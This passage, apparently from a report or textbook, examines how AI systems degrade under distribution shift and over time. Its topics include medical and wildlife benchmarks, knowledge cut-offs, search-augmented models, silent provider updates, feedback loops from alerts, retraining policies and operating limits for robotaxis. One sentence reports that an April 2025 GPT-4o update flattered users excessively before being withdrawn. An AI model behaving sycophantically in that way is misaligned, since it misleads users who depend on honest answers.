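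One dataset contains 455,954 small images from slides of lymph nodes at five hospitals, and models have to decide whether each image shows tumour tissue. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the same disease can look unfamiliar to a model. A model with ordinary training was right on 93.2% of images from hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% of images from a new hospital. Half the test images contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when it moved to the new hospital.

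One dataset used by Koh and colleagues contains 203,029 photographs taken in the wild by 323 motion-triggered cameras. The model has to identify the animal in each photograph from 182 species. Lighting, background, angle and the mix of animals vary from camera to camera. Koh and colleagues used a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, because ecologists often care most about the rare ones. The model's score fell from 47.0 on photographs from cameras used in training to 31.0 on photographs from new cameras.

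Koh and colleagues also tried existing training methods designed for such shifts, but the gaps remained. On the tissue slides, none of the three methods did better than ordinary training. More specific remedies later worked better. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, varied the stain colour during training and pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras. This beat the best previous results in new domains by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset. However, the approach requires knowing how the domains differ, and a hospital whose records define a visit differently may not discover that until something goes wrong.

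WILDS can't show how often a new domain lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a substantial drop. They left out several others they had considered, including object recognition for driving in new locations and restaurant reviews by new users, because performance barely changed.

### Predicting accuracy in a new place

Testing every model in every new domain is expensive, so it would be convenient to predict the result from a test in a familiar one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often works. They plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data. After a rescaling of the percentages, the points fell close to a straight line:

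Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose tests of several models in both places give a = 1 and b = −0.5. Another model that scores 84% in the old place should then score about 69% in the new one, and a model that scores 97.7% should score about 93%.

The claim is that the better model in the old place is usually also better in the new one, and that the loss of accuracy is predictable. Estimating a and b requires correct answers from the new place and several models to test on them. After that, the next model's accuracy in the new place can be predicted from its accuracy in the old one, without testing it there.

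The pattern held for the wildlife cameras and satellite images but was much weaker for the tissue slides. It can also fail for tabular data, as it did when accident models from California were used in Oregon.

Shortcuts are one reason for such failures. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by looking for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Relying on the tubes raises the model's accuracy on the original test but lowers it for undiagnosed patients. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo, whose research the article reports, argue that benchmarks contain no such harmful shortcut when models' accuracy on the original data closely tracks their accuracy on new data. If they are right, a good result on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model will avoid shortcuts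 elsewhere. They found this flaw in many of the commonly used image datasets they examined, which came from WILDS and a similar collection.

A strong overall trend can also hide groups for whom the trend is reversed. Suppose an old X-ray model is right for 80% of ordinary patients and 70% of patients with an undiagnosed collapsed lung. A newer model, which relies more on seeing the chest tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, is right for 90% and 40%. If the undiagnosed patients make up a tenth of the total, overall accuracy rises from 79% to 85%, so the newer model looks better even though it is much worse for the patients who most needed the X-ray.

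In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the old domain did worse. The groups they found sometimes made up more than half of the new-domain data. A search for reversals will always turn up some by chance, so the important question is whether the same examples also show a reversal in models that were not used in the search.

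A company that has already tested a dozen models in two places can fairly safely screen another of the same type by testing it in one place and using the trend across the earlier models to estimate its performance in the other, as long as that trend also holds within the groups the company cares about. A hospital buying its first sepsis model has no such trend to use, so it needs to test the model on local cases.

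### Users as part of the domain

How much a system helps also depends on the people using it. In the 2021 Michigan study, Wong and colleagues found that, of 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 (7%) in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. In many of the other cases it flagged, staff were already acting. The same alerts might help more at a hospital with fewer experienced doctors on the night shift, even if the AUROC were identical.

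With a chatbot, the user also supplies the input. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the effect of this in a randomised trial led from Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten. They asked what condition the person described might have and what that person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

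| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Part of the loss occurred because users often left out symptoms that the models needed. The rest occurred because users often didn't include a relevant condition in their final answer, even though the models mentioned one in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Users may not have been able to tell the right suggestion from the wrong ones.

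Simulated patients didn't reveal the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the user, it did better than the real participants, and its results only weakly predicted theirs. So the simulated users in the work of Laban and colleagues and in τ-bench may also be easier to help than the public.

The trial is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario and weren't in pain or frightened, and because its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that, because the models in the trial could already produce the right answers.

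### Languages and regions

Language is one of the easier user differences to study, because researchers can translate a test and keep the questions the same. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam-style questions in 29 languages. The models did well in languages with plentiful training text and markedly worse in those with little, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Some of the gap could reflect poorer translations into languages with less text, although experts reviewed the translations.

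Translating a test allows the same questions to be used across languages, but those questions still reflect what the original writers thought was worth asking. *Global MMLU* (2024) examined the widely used English test MMLU and found that 28% of its questions required culturally specific knowledge. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. A model could therefore score equally well on the English and Swahili versions of a test and still be much less accurate on Kenyan tenancy law than on American. A legal-advice charity in Nairobi would need to test the model on questions from its own clients.

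Regional gaps also occur in tasks that don't involve language. In one of the WILDS datasets, a model identifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image. Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The training data included both regions but had far fewer images from Africa, which may explain part of the gap. An aid agency using the model to map schools in Africa would find it wrong about two times in three, an error rate the agency could not easily predict from the worldwide average.

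## How performance changes over time

An AI system that does well when a hospital or office tests it can still get worse there later. Sometimes the world changes and the system doesn't. The system itself can also change, because its maker updates it or the servers running it develop a fault. In other cases, people act on the system's output and so change the outcomes it was predicting. The drop in accuracy can look much the same in each case, but retraining, the usual response, suits only some of them.

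### Models that age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how prediction error grows with the time since a model's last training. They used 32 datasets, covering patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the weather in Basel. On each dataset they tried four standard types of model: linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They simulated thousands of deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some days or months later. They recorded the ratio

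E = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at training time).

If E is 2, the squared error has doubled, which makes the typical error about 41% larger.

Model performance got worse with age in 91% of 128 pairings of model and dataset. In some pairings the error rose gradually, in others the model stayed accurate for a long time and then failed quickly, and in others the median error barely changed while the worst errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons, more so for a weather model trained on three months of data than for one trained on a full year.

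A trained model is a fixed formula, so its expected error can't rise if new cases come from the same distribution as before. A rising average error means that the distribution has changed, even if a plot of the outcomes looks steady. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from data drift. They base this partly on their datasets containing no abrupt changes, but gradual drift can also raise error. Picking training dates at random doesn't remove this effect, because drift accumulates from whatever date the model was trained.

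Their results do show that the same drift can severely degrade one model's performance and barely affect another's. For example, a random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a share price above the highest one in its training year, whereas a linear model can continue the trend.

The 91% figure also needs careful interpretation because the paper gives no threshold for how large a rise counted as degradation, and every model predicted a quantity and was trained on a single year of data. The practical meaning of E also depends on how good the model was at the start. If squared error doubles, a model that initially explained 90% of the variation in outcomes still explains 80%, while one that started at 70% drops to 40%. Vela and colleagues accepted starting values anywhere from 70% to 90%.

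### Hospital models, years later

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. The loss in performance was largest for sepsis prediction, where the old model's AUROC on patients from 2017–2019 was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those years. The loss was smaller for predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator.

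Guo and colleagues calculated what this would mean on a ward for 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom would develop sepsis. The model raises an alert if it estimates the risk of sepsis at above 10%.

| Training data | Test data | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
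| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The first row shows what the hospital would have expected from its original test. About seven years later, staff would have had one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 admissions.

Guo and colleagues then tried five domain generalisation methods, which aim to learn patterns that hold in every period. Some, like DANN, penalise a model for representing patients from different years differently. Another gives extra weight to the period with the largest errors. None did substantially better than ordinary training on the same years, even when they also used unlabelled records from 2017–2019.

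One reason is that these methods don't distinguish between kinds of shift. In the Boston data, 12.7% of patients in the first period developed sepsis, compared with 10.6% in the last. A representation that separates patients who will develop sepsis from the others must therefore differ slightly between the two periods, so penalising that difference also discourages the separation. Matching the periods also does nothing to correct concept shift. In practice, tuning usually selected a penalty too weak to have much effect on training, and stronger penalties didn't help.

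Broader training looks more promising. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to predict the next day's entries in the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients, with simple predictors built on top of it. On tasks where performance decayed, these predictors' AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for predictors that used counts of entries in the record. The gain is useful, but it was measured in a single health system.

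Much worse declines are possible. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) re-created commercial sepsis models using the same Boston hospital's records. One of them, a neural network that used the inputs of Epic's model, fell over a decade from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than guessing. This was the most striking case in the study, and the model was a reconstruction rather than Epic's own product. But a hospital that installed such a model and never checked it again would have had no obvious sign of the decline.

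### Where a language model's knowledge ends

A language model's knowledge cut-off is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Among the models tested in *BioStudyBench* (2026), stated cut-offs range from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. People start asking a model about events after its cut-off as soon as it comes out.

Performance can drop sharply at the cut-off. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured the drop with forecasting questions and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cut-offs, even when told to set aside what they knew, and 0.24 on later questions.

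Human forecasters scored about the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243), so harder questions don't explain the gap. The jump also came at different dates, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On questions whose answers weren't in their training data, the models forecast barely better than someone who always says 50%.

A model's stated cut-off date isn't a dependable guide to where its knowledge stops. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar matters. Repeating the previous month's figure would have correctly answered 47% of the numerical questions, so they excluded those questions when measuring knowledge. Guessing scored about 27% on the rest. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021,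 although its stated cut-off is December 2023.

Asking a model what it knows is also unreliable. GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. Llama-3.3-70B instead overstated its knowledge, claiming to know answers for periods up to early 2023, well past the point where its accuracy had dropped.

A model's knowledge of recent events may be thin because people are still writing about them when training begins. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested this with software libraries, ready-made code that programmers build on. Every library version in the test predates the training cut-offs of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the models still did worse on newer versions where the library's commands had changed. They did equally well across versions on commands that had stayed the same. The paper attributes the decline to how much code using each version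 existed at training time. If that is right, programmers can expect trouble with libraries released shortly before the cut-off as well as after it.

A single date is therefore a poor summary. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, use two. They wrote 200 financial questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 and fit a curve to a model's monthly accuracy. The curve stays at a high level H until month s, then falls in a straight line to a low level L at month b:

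A(m) = H − (H − L) × (m − s)/(b − s), for months m between s and b.

Users should rely on the model for facts only up to s. If they need the model not to know the facts, as in a forecasting test, they should use only months from b onwards.

### What search restores

Most people now use language models that can search the web, and search recovers much of the lost accuracy. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, answered 24 of 103 questions correctly (23.3%). With its own search tool, it answered 93.5% correctly, excluding questions it declined to answer.

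Many of the remaining errors followed a superficial search. In August 2026, Luna endorsed the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. It had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. Across seven model configurations that received identical search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened and cited one.

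That comparison alone doesn't show that reading the page would have prevented the error, since the questions on which models skip reading may differ from those on which they read. Walters and colleagues therefore put the right Wikipedia page into the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b endorsed none of the outdated claims, compared with 14 when it had to find the page itself. Qwen3-8b, a much smaller model, still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16, even though the current answer was in its prompt.

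Search helps less when sources conflict. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions that required several steps of reasoning about changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 11.8% to 16.0%. When the two strongest models failed, they had usually found the evidence they needed, but were often misled by other pages. A newer page may answer a slightly different question, such as who holds a record in the United States rather than worldwide, so always trusting the newest page wouldn't fix this.

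Answer keys go out of date too. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their test and found that 76% of the faulty ones were wrong because the facts had changed since the answers were written. A model that gives the current answer to such a question loses marks, so an old benchmark can show a decline in performance when the model hasn't got worse.

### One name, several systems

In the cases so far, the trained model stayed the same, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can't assume it will stay the same.

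*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the evidence showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the original study's test was prime. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really working out the answer. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when someone pasted in the whole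 reply. The original study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

They were right about the original test, but some of the decline remained when Chen and colleagues later repeated it with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that gives the same answer every time would get 50%, which fits the June result but not the March one.

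For a user, the difference between behaviour and ability matters mainly because it determines the fix. A company whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly would have seen failures on those problems rise from 48% to 90%, whether or not the model could still program. But if formatting marks are the cause, a line of code that strips them will fix the problem, and the company doesn't need to look for another model.

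Quality can also fall when nobody meant to change anything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that affected its Claude models that August and September:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic balanced the load then made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
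- A faulty server setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so that an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A bug in the software that prepares the model's calculations for the chips sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

All of these faults were in the systems around the model, and Anthropic had not retrained the model itself. The company's evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing error also affected users unevenly, because a server of the wrong kind that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-up messages too. Some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. An average over all requests would have hidden most of this difference between users.

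Developers can also deliberately update a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Tests of GPT-4o a month earlier had been run on a different version.

More recent measurements show how much a model's performance depends on the tools it uses. GPT-5.6 Luna answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time when it used its own search tool. When Walters and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of search results and their own tools for reading them, it did so 9.9% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its built-in one.

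The name of a model therefore identifies only part of what produces an answer. The rest includes the provider's hidden instructions, the sampling settings, the search tool and its index, any safety filters, and the servers and their software. Some providers sell dated versions and promise not to retrain them. These versions are worth paying for, but the other parts can still change, so a buyer who wants to know whether the service has changed has to keep testing it with the same cases.

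### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. It flags 100 patients, who each have a 40% risk without treatment, and leaves 900 unflagged, who each have a 2% risk. If nobody were treated, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would deteriorate, so the model would have flagged 40 of 58 cases, or 69%.

Now suppose that staff treat every flagged patient and prevent three-quarters of the cases, so only 10 of the 100 deteriorate. The hospital's records show a predicted rate of 40% and an observed rate of 10%, so the model appears to badly overestimate risk. It also seems to have caught only 10 of 28 cases, or 36%. The model is as good as before, but its measured performance has dropped because treatment kept 30 patients well.

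Retraining on those records could undo the benefit. The new model would estimate the risk for patients like these at 10%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 15%, the model would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and 40 of the next 100 would deteriorate. Retraining on the new records would raise the estimate back to 40%, and the cycle would repeat.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general form. Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution of data. In their version, the distribution D(θ) depends on which model is in use. They call a model θ* performatively stable if

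θ* = the θ that minimises expected loss on data from D(θ*).

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it helps to produce gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly and smoothly enough to changes in the model and the loss is suitably curved. The hospital example breaks the smoothness condition, because a small change in estimated risk around 15% decides whether a patient gets treatment. It has no stable estimate, since an estimate above the threshold leads to a 10% rate and one below it leads to a 40% rate.

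Stable performance isn't always good, either. A model might wrongly predict that certain patients will die even with treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction, more of those patients die and the model looks accurate. Retraining on these outcomes would reinforce the error, and monitoring accuracy would not reveal the harm.

The solution is to estimate what would have happened without the alert. The hospital must at least record who received which treatment and when. Comparing treated with untreated patients can still mislead, because staff choose whom to treat. A randomised comparison gives much stronger evidence. For example, the hospital could introduce the alerts on different wards at different times, in random order.

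### Testing in time order

The usual way to test a model is to train it on a random four-fifths or so of the data and test it on the rest. This random split measures how well the model does on more cases from the same period. Someone deciding whether to use the model next year needs a time-ordered test, which means training it on data up to some date and testing it only on later cases.

Testing on a random split of past flights can overstate how well a model will predict delays in use. If a storm closes an airport one afternoon, a random split puts most of that day's flights in the training data and the rest in the test. The model can learn from the training flights that delays were common that day and use this to predict delays in the test flights. If an airline used the model on the morning of the storm, the model would not have been trained on any of that day's flights.

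A fair test should also leave a gap between the training data and the test period. If it takes a year to find out whether a borrower repays, a lender setting up a model in January 2026 has complete outcomes only for loans made before January 2025. Training the test model on later loans would give it outcomes that the lender won't have in practice.

Testing a language model in time order means asking it about events that happened after its training. Tests that don't do this can greatly overestimate accuracy. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.2% of the forecasting questions in *WorldReasoner* (2026) without looking anything up, but its accuracy was 52.7% after the removal of 65 questions that were already open before the model's cut-off.

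Telling the model to pretend that it is an earlier date doesn't solve the problem. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, it claimed to already know 1% of outcomes instead of 39%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. *BioStudyBench* instead takes every task from a biomedical paper that first appeared after the cut-offs of all the models it tests. It excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier drafts were already online.

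Testing on one later period also gives only one sample of future performance, so it's better to repeat the test with several starting dates and look at the trend. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with three hypothetical agents that all average 10 points. One holds steady, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and finishes lowest. Their averages don't show that the third is a poor choice for long-term use.

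Even a careful time-ordered test uses records from before the system was in use, so it can't include the effects of people acting on its output.

### When to retrain

An operator can retrain a model on a schedule or wait until something seems to have gone wrong. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared these approaches on 1.35 million US loans made between 2007 and 2018. The model predicted which borrowers would default. It started with loans from before 2010, and the researchers moved forward a year at a time.

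Rahman and Tabassum's triggered policy calculates a drift score each year from how much borrowers' characteristics have changed. If drift is low, it does nothing. If drift is moderate and the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate, it recalibrates the model, which adjusts the probabilities but not the ranking of borrowers. If drift is severe, it retrains the model. They charged 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration.

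| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

Recalibration couldn't improve the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. The triggered policy retrained once in nine years and got about 60% of the improvement in AUROC that yearly retraining did, for about a quarter of the cost. The exact saving is uncertain because one retraining and two recalibrations account for only 7 of the policy's 12 units of cost at the stated prices. The other 5 may be for the initial training, which isn't charged to the policy of never updating.

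Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the triggered policy also had the steadiest performance. Its average year-to-year change, summed across AUROC and calibration error, was 0.0286, compared with 0.0309 for yearly retraining. This evidence is weak because the 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066), and the method used to compute them resamples the years without preserving their order, although year-to-year change depends on that order. The figure for never updating, 0.0321, falls outside its own interval, which starts at 0.033. Steadiness is also an odd goal, since a model that performs equally badly every year would count as perfectly steady.

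A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years of data on which they evaluated it. They tried 23 distinct policies and picked one with low cost and little variation. A lender in 2010 could not have done that, because it would not have had data from the later years. This is the same mistake as using a random split to test a model, but applied to the retraining policy. A fair test would set the thresholds on the early years and evaluate them on the later ones.

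The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, retraining on a fixed schedule every four or five years, which would cost about as much as the triggered policy and might do equally well. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the data being newer. The original model had only two and a half years of loans to learn from, so retraining may have helped partly by adding more loans.

In the study, retraining once captured much of the benefit of retraining every year on these loans. The study doesn't show that timing retraining by a trigger works better than following a fixed schedule. Triggers are particularly difficult to use in lending because the defaults that would reveal a decline in performance happen years after the loan is made. A drift score is available sooner, but it can flag harmless shifts and miss concept shift.

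Both approaches also assume that the new records are suitable for training. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so each retraining uses only people whom an earlier model approved. In the hospital example, a trigger based on measured decline would start retraining because the alerts were working. Before retraining starts, someone has to check why performance fell.

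## Describing the environment a system will work in

An operator can tell that conditions have changed only if someone recorded the original ones. The description has to name the factors that affect success and the range of values each can take, and ideally how often each value occurs. Makers of driverless cars have detailed standards for the factors and ranges because they have to decide exactly where and when a car may drive itself.

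### Operating limits for driverless cars

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. The usual definition, which ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* quotes, comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International.

The level of automation determines what has to happen at those limits. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), technically equivalent to J3016, gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in freeway traffic jams. When the traffic clears, the car has left its ODD and a person has to take over. A Level 4 car may have no driver, so the system has to reach a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition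 Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. Pulling onto a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on would qualify.

It is less clear whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. A critique published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer and can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, so it could count under J3016. The critique proposes a stricter test, which compares the stop with what a working system could have done with the same car on the same road. The stricter test seems right, because otherwise a maker could meet the requirement with a car that only ever stops in its lane.

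ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as junctions, lanes and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include rain, wind, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are other road users and the car itself. A maker can include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in combination with another. The boundaries have to be objective, such as "no more than 10 mm of rain an hour" rather than "no heavy rain".

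ISO distinguishes a car's operational design domain (ODD) from its target operational domain, the conditions where the car will work. If a car will work in a city that floods, floods belong to its target domain even if its ODD excludes them. ISO accepts that no ODD definition will in practice cover everything a car may meet. The car therefore needs fallback manoeuvres for when it leaves its ODD, and testers should test it both inside and outside the ODD.

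### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, limits its cars to certain areas, road types and weather conditions. It has widened those limits in steps, opening a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and starting to take passengers on freeways in late 2025. By May 2026 it was operating in 10 major cities and providing over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that volume, a condition that affects one trip in 100,000 comes up about five times a week.

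On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports, from the regulator's documents, that on higher-speed roads the cars could detect standing water and slow down, but might then drive on instead of stopping. A better flood sensor might not have helped, because the fault was in how the cars responded to water they had detected.

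While working on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and revised its maps to keep cars away from places that flood. Both measures narrow the operational design domain (ODD). They are quick to apply, but they depend on someone predicting where and when flooding will occur.

That prediction proved difficult on 18 November 2026, when a storm hit the San Francisco Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. By the time it paused the service at about 11 a.m., one car had blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was out of action elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded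 streets.

A robotaxi that stops at a flood is much safer than one that drives in, so the November failures look milder than the April one. Under the stricter test, they still count as failures if other drivers were turning round and leaving, but not if nobody could get through, because stopping was then the best any driver could have done.

The pause also shows how coarse a weather limit can be. Flooding varies from street to street, but Waymo paused service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Pausing too early strands passengers who could have travelled safely, while pausing too late leaves some cars stuck. The same local outlet reports that state regulators had barred Waymo from California freeways the day before, after a series of safety incidents. If so,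 the limits on where Waymo could drive, which it had widened a year earlier, narrowed again for reasons other than weather.

### Parameters and data in aviation

Aircraft engineers start from the data a system will receive rather than from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by listing parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often values occur over a period. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as air temperature, some describe the flight, such as altitude, and others describe the health of the aircraft. Because of the last group, designers must decide whether the system should still work with, for example, a failed sensor.

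Their example is a component that helps an aircraft take off. It has two parameters, altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The specified ranges are

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft.

These ranges define a rectangle, but the true ODD is a smaller shape inside it, because some combinations can't happen. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would mean an aircraft standing on a runway, and Kaakai and colleagues note that there are no runways that high. The machine-learning model inside the component has an even smaller ODD, because there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train it on. The rest of the component has to handle those take-offs.

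The specified range can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The designers must either exclude cargo aircraft or raise the limit to about Mach 0.5 and collect data to support the higher limit.

The paper classifies the inputs that a system can meet, and some of the categories are hard to notice in operation.

| Category | Example from the take-off component |
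|---|---|
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level, for the model |
| Outlier: outside the ODD | An altitude of 20,000 ft |
| Inlier: looks valid because of a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty: looks valid because the ODD lacks a parameter | A take-off in air much warmer than in the training data |

A simple range check catches the outlier but misses the inlier and the novelty. In the novelty example, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model receives a Mach number that looks ordinary and gives a response meant for different conditions.

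The figures in the example exaggerate the effect. The Mach number falls from 0.3 to 0.225, but temperature alone could cause that only if the air at 14,000 feet warmed from about −13°C to about 190°C. A realistic rise of 40°C would lower the Mach number by about 7%. The general point still holds, as it did for the employment model whose data left out education. Kaakai and colleagues say that an operator may be unable to detect novelty, because anyone who knew which feature to look for would have included it in the ODD.

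#### Why separate frequencies aren't enough

Ranges don't give an operational profile, and neither do separate frequencies for each parameter. Suppose it rains on 10% of a robotaxi's trips and 30% of its trips are at night. The car fails on 10% of trips that are both rainy and dark, and on 0.1% of all others. If j is the share of trips that are both, the failure rate is

0.1% + 9.9% × j.

The two frequencies only show that it is both raining and dark between 0 and 10% of the time. If it never rains at night, the failure rate is 0.1%. If rain and darkness are independent, they coincide 3% of the time and the failure rate is about 0.4%. If it only rains at night, the failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the lowest figure. A useful profile therefore needs the joint distribution, at least of factors that are dangerous in combination.

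### Choosing the factors

Designers can look for factors by reasoning from the intended use or by examining data. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the US National Academies, concludes that designers must combine the two methods and need better tools for both.

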